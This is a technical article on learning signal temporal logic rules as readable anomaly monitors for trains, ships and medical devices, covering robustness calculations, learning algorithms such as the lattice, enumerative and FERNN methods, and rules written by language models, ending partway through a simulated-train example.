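# Learned temporal-logic rules as readable anomaly monitors for vehicles and medical devices

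## Temporal-logic rules as monitors of sensor data

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a machine's sensor values while the machine is working and raises an alarm when those values break a rule. For a train, the rule might be "speed is always below 34.3 m/s". The monitor checks each new speed reading and alerts the person or system supervising the train at the first reading of 34.3 m/s or more.

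The designers decide what happens after an alarm. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020), an overview of how engineers build such monitors, describes one option, in which the regular controller hands over to a far simpler, formally verified controller that shuts the system down gracefully. Before an alarm, the monitor should have no influence on the machine.

Engineers usually write monitoring rules by hand, from requirements. Schirmer (2026), for example, shows how aviation safety documents map to monitors for unmanned aircraft. By contrast, Fronda and Abbas (2022) report in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas* that a learning program produced the train rule from recorded runs of a simulated train, half of them with the brakes disabled. A rule like this is short enough for a person to read and dispute, which is the main reason to want one. The question is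 whether such learned rules can serve as auditable safety monitors for trains, road vehicles, and medical devices.

### The language of the rules

A trace is a recorded sequence of sensor values over time, such as a train's speed for 100 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about traces of real-valued signals. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*.

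The smallest STL rule compares a signal with a number, as in v < 34.3, where v is the speed. The number is the rule's bound. A comparison is true or false at each moment, and "not", "and" and "or" combine comparisons in the ordinary way. Three temporal operators then extend a condition over time. Each can carry a window [a, b], in seconds counted from the current moment:

- G[a, b] φ, "always": the condition φ holds at every moment in the window.
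- F[a, b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment in the window.
- φ U[a, b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds at every moment before that.

The train rule, G(v < 34.3), has no time window, so it covers the whole trace. An example of "until" is the rule that the following car in a car-following system keeps moving until its gap to the car in front settles between 6 and 12 metres. This rule is simplified here from *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026).

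The formal grammar is smaller than this list suggests. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, write it in one line:

φ := true | f(x) ~ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here f(x) ~ c compares a function of the signals with a constant, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other operators can be defined from the basic ones. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ", which means there is no moment at which φ fails.

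Rules can nest. In a typical example from *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), G[0, 100]((T > 100) → F[0, 5](T < 90)) requires that whenever the temperature T exceeds 100 degrees during the next 100 minutes, it falls below 90 within five minutes. The order of the operators matters. G F(v < 25) requires the speed v to keep coming back below 25 m/s, while F G(v < 25) requires it to drop below 25 at some point and stay there. A rule's structure is its operators and variables, in order, with the numbers left blank. A learning program must find both a structure and the bounds that fill in the blanks.

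These operators all refer to later moments, but a live monitor has only the data received so far. STL therefore also has past-time versions. "Historically φ" means that φ has held at every moment so far, "once φ" means that φ has held at least once, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some past moment and φ has held from then on. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) describes a monitoring tool that accepts only past-time operators, so every verdict depends only on data already received. Fronda and Abbas use the same operators in their learner. For the speed rule on a finished trace, "historically v < 34.3" is true at the last sample exactly when "always v < 34.3" is true at the first.

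### Robustness, worked by hand

A monitor that reports only "true" or "false" discards information that a supervisor could use. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, give the example of a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a takeoff command. With one minute left, a drone 10 feet short is less worrying than one 100 feet short, though neither has met the requirement yet.

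Robustness is a signed number that supplies this missing distance. It is positive when a trace satisfies a rule and negative when the trace breaks it, and its size is the margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, treated it for real-valued signals. Several versions exist. The one below is the commonest in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026):

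- v < c has robustness c − v, and v > c has robustness v − c.
- "Not φ" has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" takes the minimum of the two robustness values, and "φ or ψ" the maximum.
- "Always φ" takes the minimum of φ's robustness over the window, and "eventually φ" the maximum.

For "φ until ψ", each moment in the window gets a value, which is the smaller of ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's lowest robustness before it. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values.

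Suppose a train's speed over five samples, one second apart, is 27, 31, 33, 36 and 32 m/s, and two rules monitor it. The first, G[0, 4](v < 34.3), is the speed limit. The second, F[0, 4](v < 24.9), means that the speed is below 24.9 m/s at some moment. The 24.9 m/s bound comes from a longer rule that Jones, Kong and Belta learned for a simulated train in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014). In normal running, that train's brakes make its speed rise and fall, so if it never slows, its brakes may have failed.

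| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | 34.3 − v | Lowest so far | 24.9 − v | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 7.3 | 7.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 31 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −8.1 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 36 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 2.3 | −1.7 | −7.1 | −2.1 |

The "always" rule has robustness −1.7, the minimum of the third column, and the "eventually" rule has robustness −2.1, the maximum of the fifth. Both values are negative, so the trace breaks both rules. A live monitor of the speed limit needs to store only the latest value in the "lowest so far" column. At each sample, it compares that value with the new margin and keeps the smaller. A monitor for a "once" rule keeps the larger.

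The robustness of −1.7 means that the verdict would stay the same even if every sensor reading were off by up to, but not including, 1.7 m/s. But this value comes from a single sample, so one faulty reading of 36 m/s gives the same robustness as an hour at 36 m/s. A designer who wants to ignore brief spikes can nest the operators. The rule G[0, 2] F[0, 2](v < 34.3) fails only if the speed stays at or above 34.3 m/s for a whole two-second window, and the trace in the table satisfies it with robustness 2.3. However, the nested rule takes longer to raise an alarm when the train really is running away.

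Robustness also identifies traces that a rule only narrowly accepted or rejected. In a test on a simple one-variable system, a rule learned by Jones and colleagues misclassified one of 100 new traces, an attack that it accepted with a robustness of 0.0018. A reviewer who checked the accepted traces in order of increasing robustness would probably have found the attack early. But robustness measures distance from the rule's bound, so it indicates how close the train is to derailing only to the extent that the bound does.

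### Early and late alarms

The readings violate the table's speed-limit rule at 3 s, and no later reading can undo the violation. The "eventually" rule has a provisional score of −2.1 from the first sample, but a monitor should not raise an alarm yet, because a reading of 24 m/s at the last sample would satisfy the rule. The violation becomes definite only at 4 s, when the window closes.

Kenwright and colleagues build this difference into their monitors by allowing three verdicts: true, false and unknown. An "always" rule can become false at any sample but true only at the end of its window, and the reverse holds for "eventually". An "until" rule can fail either during its window or at the end. If the following car stops before the gap has settled, the rule fails at once; if the car keeps moving but the gap never settles, it fails at the end of the window.

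A live monitor can catch a violation of an "always" rule with no time window, but it can never confirm that the rule holds, because that would require observing an infinite future. An "eventually" rule with no window can never raise an alarm on a running machine, because the event could still happen later. Such a rule may sort finished recordings well and still be useless as a live monitor.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes how to compute, at each moment, the range of values that the final robustness could still take. Suppose the train's speed can only be between 0 and 50 m/s. After the sample at 2 s, the final robustness of the speed-limit rule could be anywhere from −15.7 to 1.3. The reading of 36 lowers the upper end to −1.7, and once the upper end is negative, the rule is broken whatever the later readings are. At that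 moment, the range for the "eventually" rule is still −2.1 to 24.9.

Jones and colleagues faced this delay when monitoring their train. Their full rule was F[0, 100)(F[10, 69)(v < 24.9) ∧ F[13.9, 44.2)(v > 17.66)). Its combined windows reach up to 169 seconds ahead, longer than the 100-second runs, so for live monitoring they scored a shortened rule that covered only the data received so far. Many normal runs began with negative robustness, so an alarm at the first negative score would have stopped trains that were working properly. By about 40 seconds, the scores of all but two attacked runs were clearly separate from those of the normal runs. That is early for forensic use, but perhaps not early enough for a train without brakes.

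Past-time operators do not remove this delay. The rule "once in the last four seconds the speed was below 24.9" can be evaluated at every sample, but a failure is meaningful only after four seconds of data. Sometimes the delay is deliberate. Thomsen and colleagues monitored a simulated incubator with a rule that gives the heater 360 seconds to recover after the temperature falls to its minimum. Their monitor detected the fault they injected, an open lid. Without the 360-second allowance, the rule would presumably have flagged ordinary dips as faults too.

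Computing time is a much smaller problem. On a laptop, Thomsen and colleagues' program took about 0.3 microseconds per reading for a nested temperature-style rule, and about 470 microseconds when it tracked the full range of possible robustness values.

### Counting errors

A rule used as a monitor can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a normal trace that the rule flags, and a missed anomaly is an anomalous trace that it accepts. The misclassification rate, which is the quantity that Jones and colleagues set out to minimise, adds the two together:

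misclassification rate = (false alarms + missed anomalies) / number of traces

The misclassification rate doesn't distinguish missed anomalies from false alarms. A rule that makes four mistakes on a test set of 50 normal and 50 anomalous traces has a rate of 0.04 whichever kind they are. If all four are missed anomalies, the rule overlooks 8% of faults but never disturbs a healthy train, whereas if all four are false alarms, it catches every fault but stops 8% of healthy runs. In service where one run in a thousand is faulty, the
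second version would produce about 80 false alarms for each real one, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a misclassification rate of 0.001 on the same traffic.

The rate also doesn't measure when a rule raises the alarm. Each trace gets a single verdict, so a rule that flags a runaway train in the last second of the recording scores the same as one that flags it after ten seconds. Schwenger describes a timing check in which developers mark the points in recorded traces where they expect an alarm, run the monitor, and compare its alarms with those marks. Learned rules would benefit from the same check, though it requires someone who can say when the alarm should have come.

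### What a rule offers that a support vector machine does not

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) was an established method for anomaly detection before anyone learned STL rules for the task. It learns from data that are mostly normal. A 100-second speed trace with one reading per second can be treated as a point with 100 coordinates. The SVM maps such points into a space with many more dimensions and fits a surface there that separates the normal points from the rest. To judge a new trace, the program typically measures its similarity to stored training traces, multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a cut-off.

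This may work very well, but an engineer who asks why a particular trace failed gets a list of weights and stored traces, which usually can't be reduced to a statement about speed. Jones and colleagues make this complaint about learned surfaces in general. They keep much of the SVM's objective, including a penalty for boundaries that take in too much, but replace the surface with an STL formula.

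A formula can also be unclear. For the one-variable system, Jones and colleagues learned F[0, 3)(G[0.5, 2)(y > 0.9634)). They translate this as y exceeding 0.9634 at every point between 0.5 and 2 seconds in the future, which omits the outer "eventually" that lets the 1.5-second stretch start later. Other readers could make the same mistake, since even the people who devised the method did.

### Five conditions for an auditable safety monitor

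The case for learned rules tends to run from "the rule is short and its error is low" to "people can trust it as a monitor". Several things have to be true in between. A learned rule is an auditable safety monitor only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its bound is tight enough to raise the alarm in time. With a bound of 37 m/s instead of 34.3, the trace in the table passes with 1 m/s to spare. A bound far above normal speeds may still separate the recorded runs, if the faulty trains in them all went very fast in the end.
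2. The search found a rule near the best available. Learning programs try structures and bounds one after another or improve them in small steps, and they can stop at a poor rule when a better one exists.
3. Its variables track the hazard. If every faulty run in the recordings happened to take place in summer, a rule about cabin temperature could sort them without a single error.
4. Its error stays low on new data, which for a medical device means patients who were not in the recordings.
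5. A reader can tell what it permits and forbids.

The fifth condition helps with some of the others. Someone who knows the railway line can see at once that a limit of 60 m/s is useless, or that cabin temperature has nothing to do with brakes. But they cannot tell from reading G(v < 34.3) whether the search missed a better rule or how often this one will be wrong next year. Answering those questions requires comparing the rule with rival rules and testing it on new recordings.

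## How a rule is learned from recorded traces

Choosing a rule's structure is a different kind of problem from setting its numbers, which include the bounds and the start and end of any time window. A program can improve the numbers in small steps, but it has to choose the structure from distinct options, such as "always" and "eventually", that have no intermediate forms.

Many early programs found only the numbers in a rule. An engineer supplied the rule with blanks for them, such as "the speed settles below c within τ seconds", and the program found values for c and τ. Kong, Jones and Belta object in *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* that such a program cannot derive new knowledge from the data, because the engineer has already decided what kind of rule to look for.

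Leaving the structure open makes the search much larger. Suppose that each comparison and each operator adds one to a rule's length, and that a rule may use "not", "always", "eventually", "and", "or", "until" and "implies". If a rule can require each signal to be above or below a bound, the number of structures is:

| Length | One signal | Two signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 34 | 100 |
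| 4 | 198 | 684 |
| 5 | 1,282 | 5,828 |
| 6 | 8,646 | 48,972 |

Many of these structures are duplicates ("not always not" means "eventually"), but the program has to fit numbers again for each duplicate it doesn't detect. The lattice method forbids most structures. The enumerative method starts at the top of the list and stops early. FERNN trains a single network that contains many structures at once.

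The learned rule depends as much on the data as on the search. In labelled data, someone has marked each trace as normal (+1) or anomalous (−1), so the program can count a rule's false alarms and missed anomalies as it searches. Without labels, it cannot count these errors, so it has to assume that anomalies are rare and look different from everything else.

### The lattice method

In the first version, published by Kong and four co-authors in 2014, every rule had the form "at some moment, if this cause occurs, that effect follows". The program learned the effect from the later part of each trace, so someone had to specify where that part began. Kong and colleagues' newer version removes this requirement. Each of its building blocks applies "always" or "eventually" to one comparison over a time window. "And" and "or" join the blocks, and a single "eventually" encloses the whole formula. The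 language has no "until", and it cannot express G F(v < 25), the requirement that the speed keep coming back below 25 m/s.

In exchange, the program can arrange the permitted structures from stricter to weaker. One structure is stricter than another if, whatever numbers fill the blanks, every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Two facts supply most of the order:

- "A and B" is stricter than A, and A is stricter than "A or B".
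- "Always v < c" is stricter than "eventually v < c" over the same window, because a speed that is below c throughout the window is below c at some moment in it.

Drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each structure to the weaker ones, this order tells the program which way to move when a rule makes too many errors of one kind. The search on labelled data goes as follows:

1. Begin with the single building blocks. Each signal has four of them, since the operator can be "always" or "eventually" and the comparison can point either way. A ship's position, with coordinates x and y, gives eight.
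2. Find good numbers for each structure in turn. If a rule's misclassification rate is low enough, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, prune the graph by deleting a fixed number of the worst structures.
4. Grow the graph by joining each remaining structure to a building block that did well. If the rule accepted too many anomalous traces, join them with "and", which makes the rule stricter. If it flagged too many normal traces, use "or".
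5. Rank the new structures by the average score of the shorter ones they came from, and return to step 2 with the most promising first. At a preset maximum length, return the best rule found.

The paper's prose swaps "and" and "or" in step 4, but its algorithm for streaming data uses them as written here.

The program sets the numbers in step 2 by simulated annealing. It starts from a guess and changes the numbers at random, keeping every change that lowers the cost function. It also keeps some changes that raise it, which helps it leave a poor region, but it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on. Given unlimited time, the method tends towards the best setting, but there is no proven bound on how close it gets in a run of a given length.

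The cost that it lowers is not the misclassification rate. For M traces with labels pᵢ and robustness values rᵢ, it is

cost = (1/M) Σ max(0, m − pᵢrᵢ) + λ × (number of comparisons in the rule)

where m is a small margin and λ is the price of a longer rule. Take m = 0.1. A normal train run with robustness 1.3 adds nothing to the sum, and a normal run with robustness −1.7 adds 1.8. An anomalous run that the rule accepts with robustness 0.5 adds 0.6. The sum therefore charges for how wrong a verdict is, and this can change which rule wins. One trace on the wrong side by 10 m/s costs 10.1, while five traces on the wrong side by 1 m/s cost 5.5 together. The program would prefer the rule with five errors.

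Kong and colleagues tested the method on simulated ships approaching a harbour. Normal ships sailed through a narrow passage to the port, while some anomalous ships made a detour to an island and others loitered near a ferry and turned back to sea. From 100 labelled traces, the program took about 22 minutes to learn the rule F[0, 320)(G[28, 227)(y > 21.73) ∧ G[308, 313)(x < 34.51)), which had a misclassification rate of 0.095. The bound on y requires ships to stay away from the island, and the bound on x requires them to get near the port. The time windows are harder to explain, because the description of the harbour gives no reason why a ship should be near the port for the five minutes from minute 308. Those minutes are counted from a starting moment that may fall anywhere in the first 320 minutes.

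Another version of the program learns from traces that arrive one at a time. When the current rule misclassifies a new trace, or classifies it correctly by only a small margin, the program adjusts each number in the rule slightly in the direction that improves the trace's robustness. It periodically combines rules that perform well, using the same "and" and "or" test. After 2,000 traces, the rate was 0.0885.

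### Learning without labels

Jones and colleagues use the same graph for unlabelled traces but need a different cost, because a program that doesn't know which traces are anomalous cannot count its errors. They adapt the objective of the one-class support vector machine. For N traces, the program looks for a rule φ and a gap ε that minimise

d(φ) + (1/νN) Σ μᵢ − ε

where μᵢ is zero if trace i satisfies the rule with robustness above ε/2, and otherwise is the shortfall, ε/2 − rᵢ. Each part has a different job:

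- The gap ε is the separation that the program tries to put between the traces it accepts and the traces it flags. The minus sign rewards a wide gap.
- The sum of the μᵢ penalises the rule for each trace that breaks it or satisfies it too narrowly. Since most traces are normal, a good rule should leave few of them short.
- The number ν is the user's upper estimate of the share of anomalous traces. It sets the price of a shortfall.
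- The tightness function d charges for loose bounds. Without it, v < 1000 would do splendidly, since every train satisfies it by a huge margin.

With 50 traces and ν = 0.1, the divisor νN is 5. If the gap is 2 m/s, a trace with robustness 3 adds nothing to the objective, while a trace with robustness −1.7 falls 2.7 short of half the gap and adds 2.7/5 = 0.54. Widening the gap by 1 m/s subtracts 1 from the objective, but it also increases every existing shortfall by 0.5 m/s, which adds 0.1 per trace. Widening therefore lowers the objective overall as long as fewer than ten traces fall short. Doubling ν raises this limit to twenty traces.

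The objective does not distinguish dangerous unusual traces from harmless ones. If three runs in fifty include a legitimate emergency stop, the objective favours excluding them as much as it would favour excluding three runs with failed brakes. If half the trains in a fleet had developed the same fault, the faulty behaviour would count as normal.

### The enumerative method

Mohammadinejad and colleagues keep the full set of operators and work through the table of structures from shortest to longest. Their program first tries single comparisons. It then puts "not", "eventually" or "always" in front of each structure it already has, and from length 3 onwards it also joins pairs of shorter structures with "and", "or", "until" or "implies". It stores every structure it makes and uses them to build the next length.

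Before fitting a new structure's numbers, the program checks whether the structure duplicates an earlier one. No algorithm can decide this in every case, so the program compares grids of robustness values, each called a signature in the paper. To make a grid, it picks a few traces and a few settings of the numbers at random and computes the robustness for every combination. Most of the experiments used three traces and five settings, which gives 15 values. If the grid matches one in the database, the program skips the structure. For instance, "v < c" and "not v > c" both have robustness c − v, so if the first is already in the database, the program skips the second. The program would also wrongly skip a structure that differs from an earlier one only on traces outside the sample.

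Signatures cut the running time by at most about a fifth, and in one test on robot failures the program ran slightly faster without them. Most searches ended after a handful of structures, before many duplicates had appeared. In the train experiment, the program found its rule at the fifth structure.

The method sets the numbers by binary search, which works because the rule is monotonic. Raising c in "always v < c" can only make the rule easier to satisfy, so if a bound of 35 accepts all the normal traces, a bound of 36 does too. Suppose three normal runs have top speeds of 29, 31 and 33 m/s, and c can lie anywhere from 0 to 50. The program tries 25, which rejects normal runs, then 37.5, which accepts them all, then 31.25 (rejects), 34.375 (accepts) and 32.8 (rejects). Each test halves the interval, and after ten tests the program has located 33 to within 0.05 m/s. This value is on the satisfaction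 boundary, where the rule accepts every normal trace but would reject at least one if c were slightly lower.

A rule with two blanks, such as G[0, τ](v < c), has a curve of boundary points, because a longer window makes the rule stricter and a higher bound makes it weaker. The program treats the possible pairs of τ and c as a rectangle and runs a binary search along the diagonal from the strictest corner to the weakest. The point where the diagonal crosses the boundary divides the rectangle into four smaller rectangles. Every pair in the one at the weakest corner gives a rule that accepts all the normal traces, and every pair in the one at the strictest corner gives a rule that rejects at least one. The boundary can run only through the other two, which the program searches in the same way until the pieces are smaller than a preset size. With three blanks there are eight pieces, and six need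 further search.

At each boundary point, the program counts the anomalous traces that the rule accepts and divides by the total number of traces. It ignores false alarms because a rule on the boundary has none in the training data. The most extreme normal run therefore sets the bound. A single freak reading of 45 m/s in a run labelled normal would move the bound from 33 to 45 m/s, however many ordinary runs there were.

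The program stops at the first rule whose error is below 0.1. Because it tries short structures first, it tends to return a short rule, but not necessarily the best one, even among rules of the same length. With 50 normal and 50 anomalous traces, a rule that accepts nine of the anomalous ones has an error of 0.09, so the search ends there, even though the rule misses 18% of the faults and the next structure might have caught them all. The problem is worse when the data are unbalanced. With 95 normal traces and five anomalous ones, a rule that accepts everything has an error of only 0.05, so the program would return the first comparison it tried. A user with few recorded faults has to lower the target error or balance the data first.

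Lowering the target makes the search take longer. Five of the experiments took between 20 seconds and three minutes. In a sixth, the program had to separate upward steps from downward steps and waves, and it tested 48 structures before finding (x < −10.31) ∧ F[0, 39.58](x > −8.75). That search took nearly 74 minutes with only 28 traces.

### FERNN

The lattice and enumerative methods both try a structure, fit its numbers, and then try another. Fronda and Abbas fit the structure and its numbers together by building a neural network out of STL operators. The network is recurrent, so it reads a trace one sample at a time and carries stored values from each sample to the next.

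Robustness suits this design. The "historically" cell, for example, keeps a running minimum, like the "lowest so far" column in the earlier train table. With φ[t] for the robustness of φ at sample t, and r[t] for the cell's output, the cells are:

- not: r[t] = −φ[t]
- and, or: r[t] = the smaller, or the larger, of φ[t] and ψ[t]
- historically: r[t] = min(φ[t], r[t−1])
- once: r[t] = max(φ[t], r[t−1])
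- since: r[t] = min(φ[t], max(r[t−1], ψ[t]))

The "since" cell needs only one stored number to track both when ψ held and whether φ has held from then on. The inner maximum is the larger of the stored value, which represents the best earlier starting point, and ψ's current robustness, which represents starting now. The outer minimum then caps the result at φ's current robustness, because a failure of φ now rules out every earlier starting point.

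A comparison is a weighted sum of the signals plus a constant, and training adjusts the weights and the constant. For example, a weight of −2 and a constant of 68.6 give 68.6 − 2v, which is positive when v is below 34.3.

If the structure were fixed, training this network would only set the bounds. Fronda and Abbas add choice blocks so that training also learns the structure. A choice block receives the outputs of two or more cells, each with its own weight, and passes on only one. A network with N two-way blocks contains up to 2ᴺ structures, so ten blocks give up to 1,024.

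Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.9 and 0.4, which would mix the inputs. The block therefore replaces its weight vector W by αB, where α is a positive number and B is one-hot, meaning that one entry is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. It uses the αB closest to W, which minimises

‖W − αB‖² = α² − 2α(W·B) + W·W

The first term is α² because B has length 1, and the last term doesn't depend on α or B. For any positive α, the best B is therefore the one that maximizes W·B. If B's non-zero entry is in position j, W·B is Wⱼ or −Wⱼ, so j should be the position of the weight with the largest absolute value, and the entry should have the same sign as that weight. This gives W·B = |Wⱼ|. Setting the derivative with respect to α, 2α − 2|Wⱼ|, to zero gives α = |Wⱼ|.

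The paper gives the answer as the largest weight, max(W), which is correct only if the weight with the largest absolute value is positive. For W = (0.3, −0.8), selecting 0.3 leaves a squared error of 0.64, while selecting −0.8 leaves 0.09. The entry −1 means the block selects the second input and negates it.

In this example, a block chooses between "historically v < 34.3" and "once v < 34.3", with weights of 0.9 and 0.4, for the five-sample train trace, whose speeds were 27, 31, 33, 36 and 32 m/s. (The real program first rescales each signal to lie between 0 and 1.) At the last sample, the first input is −1.7, the lowest margin, and the second is 7.3, the highest.

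| | "Historically" | "Once" | Output of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −1.7 | 7.3 | |
| Mixed, with the trained weights | 0.9 × −1.7 | 0.4 × 7.3 | 1.39 |
| One-hot, with B = (1, 0) and α = 0.9 | 0.9 × −1.7 | 0 | −1.53 |

The mixture accepts the trace and the one-hot block rejects it, so the mixture doesn't behave like the "historically" rule even though "historically" has more than twice the weight. Only the one-hot output corresponds to a formula someone could write down. The factor α changes the size of the output but never its sign, so a reader can ignore it.

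Training compares this output with the trace's label. Computing real robustness values would require the rule being learned, so Fronda and Abbas use the labels +1 and −1 instead. The last layer applies the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so −1.53 becomes −0.91. The error is 0.09 if the label is −1 and 1.91 if it is +1. To reduce the error, the program adjusts the stored weights, 0.9 and 0.4, rather than their one-hot version, which it recomputes on the next pass. A small adjustment usually doesn't change which operator the block selects. But if the weight of "once" overtakes that of "historically", say at 0.7 against 0.6, the block switches to "once", and its output for this trace jumps from about −1.0 to 5.1.

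Fronda and Abbas justify training on labels alone by noting that a label is the sign of the robustness. The network therefore learns the robustness function from its sign, which they also describe as learning from very noisy robustness values. They trained for up to 5,000 passes through 80% of the traces and tested on the rest.

After training, a person or a script reads the rule off the network by following the selected inputs from the last block back to the comparisons. The network computes exactly this one rule, so nobody has to trust a separate explanation of it. To get a rule about the future, such as "always v < 34.3", the program feeds in each trace backwards.

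The rule's length depends on the size of the network. Fronda and Abbas trained separate networks for lengths 2 to 6, and another with a final block that chose among the lengths and mostly selected short rules. The program can also learn time windows. It gives each past sample a weight and rounds it to either "count" or "ignore", so a window can have gaps, covering seconds 0 to 1 and 5 to 7, for example. In a small artificial test, it recovered the intended window of 1 to 3 with the bound x ≥ 0.42, at a misclassification rate of 0.08. Unlike the lattice and enumerative methods, the network doesn't need monotone bounds, but it takes much longer to train on small datasets. Rounding the weights can also make it less accurate.

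### Decision trees and genetic search

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, make every question a short STL rule, such as "is x at most 18 throughout minutes 224 to 280?". The program finds the question that best separates normal from anomalous traces, divides the traces by their answers, and repeats the process on each group. Each question has only three numbers to fit, or four in a version with nested operators, whereas the lattice method has more to fit at once with every block it adds. They also object that moving along the lattice is guaranteed to make a rule stricter or weaker but not to reduce its errors. On the harbour problem, the tree's misclassification rate was 0.004, against 0.095 for the lattice method.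 The extra data can't easily explain this, since the one-at-a-time lattice learner also saw 2,000 traces and still had a rate of 0.0885. But the tree's answer is harder to read. Its output is a single formula that joins every path ending in "normal" with "or", and one of the harbour formulas combined six questions in this way:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ ((φ₃ ∧ φ₄ ∧ φ₅) ∨ (¬φ₃ ∧ φ₆)))

Genetic search keeps a population of formulas, makes new ones by altering and recombining the better ones, and discards the worse. Bombara and colleagues describe an earlier learner that searched for formula structures in this way. It first built two probabilistic models of the machine, one from the normal traces and one from the anomalous traces, then looked for a single formula that was likely to hold in the first model and unlikely to hold in the second. They criticise the need for these models, which take an expert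 and a good deal of data to build, and report that in the published examples a designer had to guide the search substantially before it reached a satisfactory formula. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to stress these drawbacks, but the learner does depend on its models. If a model is wrong about how the machine behaves, the rule will fit the model rather than the machine.

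### STELLE and its stock of formulas

All the learners so far return one rule, which decides whether a trace is normal. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision from the rule. Its system, STELLE, starts by generating short random formulas instead of searching for one. It keeps each formula whose robustness values on a fixed set of signals differ enough from the values of formulas already kept. This is similar to how the enumerative method uses signatures, except that STELLE discards near-duplicates as well as exact duplicates.

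STELLE then scores each trace on how well it fits each formula in the stock. It weights each score by how unusual the trace's robustness would be in the other class. If the robustness is 6, and traces of the other class average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the weight is 2.5. A small neural network then classifies the trace from its weighted scores.

STELLE then builds a rule for each trace. It works out which formulas contributed most to the decision, adjusts their bounds, simplifies them and joins them with "and". In one example, simplification turns ¬G[0, 20] G[5, 10](x ≤ 0.3) into F[5, 30](x > 0.3). For each class, STELLE then selects a small set of these rules that together cover most of the training traces, and joins them with "or". The output is therefore a network plus one rule for every trace and one for every class.

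For an auditor, this rule differs from G(v < 34.3) because the network raises the alarm and the rule explains why. Ferfoglia and colleagues measure how well the rules separate the classes, which they would not need to do if the rules always agreed with the network's verdicts. An operator could discard the network and run the class rule as a monitor, but the relevant error rate would then be the rule's.

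### Rules and detectors written by language models

A language model can also write the rule. Zhang and Jain (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, describe a system at Amazon that monitors weekly stock figures for individual products. Several language models first label plots of past figures as normal or anomalous and give reasons. The system keeps a label only if all the models agree, and people review samples and correct the instructions. A language model then writes a first set of rules from the reasons and from statistics of the labelled data. A program tests the rules, reports whether they raise too many alarms or too few, and returns them to the model for revision. The cycle repeats, with a record of every earlier attempt, and the system uses a separate set of data to choose which version to keep.

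The output is a set of coded rules, any of which can raise the alarm. One flags a current value of 80 or more. Another requires a value of at least 35 that is also at least five standard deviations above the product's usual level. The rules are not STL formulas, although an engineer could rewrite many of them as past-time rules. On 10,000 products with 892 anomalies, the rules caught 91% of the anomalies, and 93% of their alarms were correct. They took about four seconds to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 took five hours to judge the same plots directly. The labels in this test also came from language models, with human review, so the figures measure how well the rules reproduce those judgements. That may be all Amazon needs for stock levels, but a brake monitor would need labels based on how the brakes behaved.

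In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026), a language model edits a short detector program over about 100 rounds. Each round, a fixed test scores the program on artificial anomalies inserted into normal data, so the search needs no labels for real anomalies. The best search used Claude Opus 4.8 and produced one program for single signals and another for several signals together. On the TSB-AD benchmark, these programs ranked first more often than any competing method on every measure.

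Berghaus calls the programs interpretable because anyone can read their source code. Reading the code shows how the method works, but it is less helpful for understanding an individual alarm. The single-signal program describes each stretch of data by 19 numbers, mostly about how its energy divides between fast and slow oscillations, and scores the stretch by how far those numbers are from those of normal stretches. An engineer trying to learn why a train failed would get little more help from this program than from a support vector machine.

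In *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis*, Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues (2026) have an expert write the temporal pattern instead of learning it from traces. The pattern picks out the part of a signal to check, such as the period when a voltage regulator's output settles after a disturbance. The expert also chooses what to measure there, such as the slope or the dominant frequency. A one-class learner, trained only on normal examples, then uses these measurements to give each trace an anomaly score, but it does not produce a rule. They chose this design because experts can often recognise a harmful oscillation by eye but struggle to define it mathematically. A learner restricted to short STL formulas may also struggle to define it.

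## Loose bounds and the train speed limit

Since 2014, researchers have tried several of these learners on the same example, a simulated three-car train whose brakes can fail. The learned rules differ, even though their error rates are nearly the same. The enumerative method produced a speed limit of 34.3 m/s and FERNN a limit of 39.8 m/s, yet each rule misclassifies 3% of the traces. On a real line, that difference could affect whether an alarm comes in time.

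### The simulated train

In the original version, by Jones and colleagues, each car has its own electronically controlled air brake. When the speed passes 28.5 m/s, each brake engages after a random delay, so the train keeps gaining speed for a while before it slows. When the speed drops below 20 m/s, the brakes release, also after random delays. The recorded speed includes sensor noise, typically about 0.5 m/s either way. An attacker can disable one, two or all three brakes, but the learning experiment used only attacks on all three, which are presumably the easiest to detect. The experiment used 50 traces, seven of them from attacked trains.

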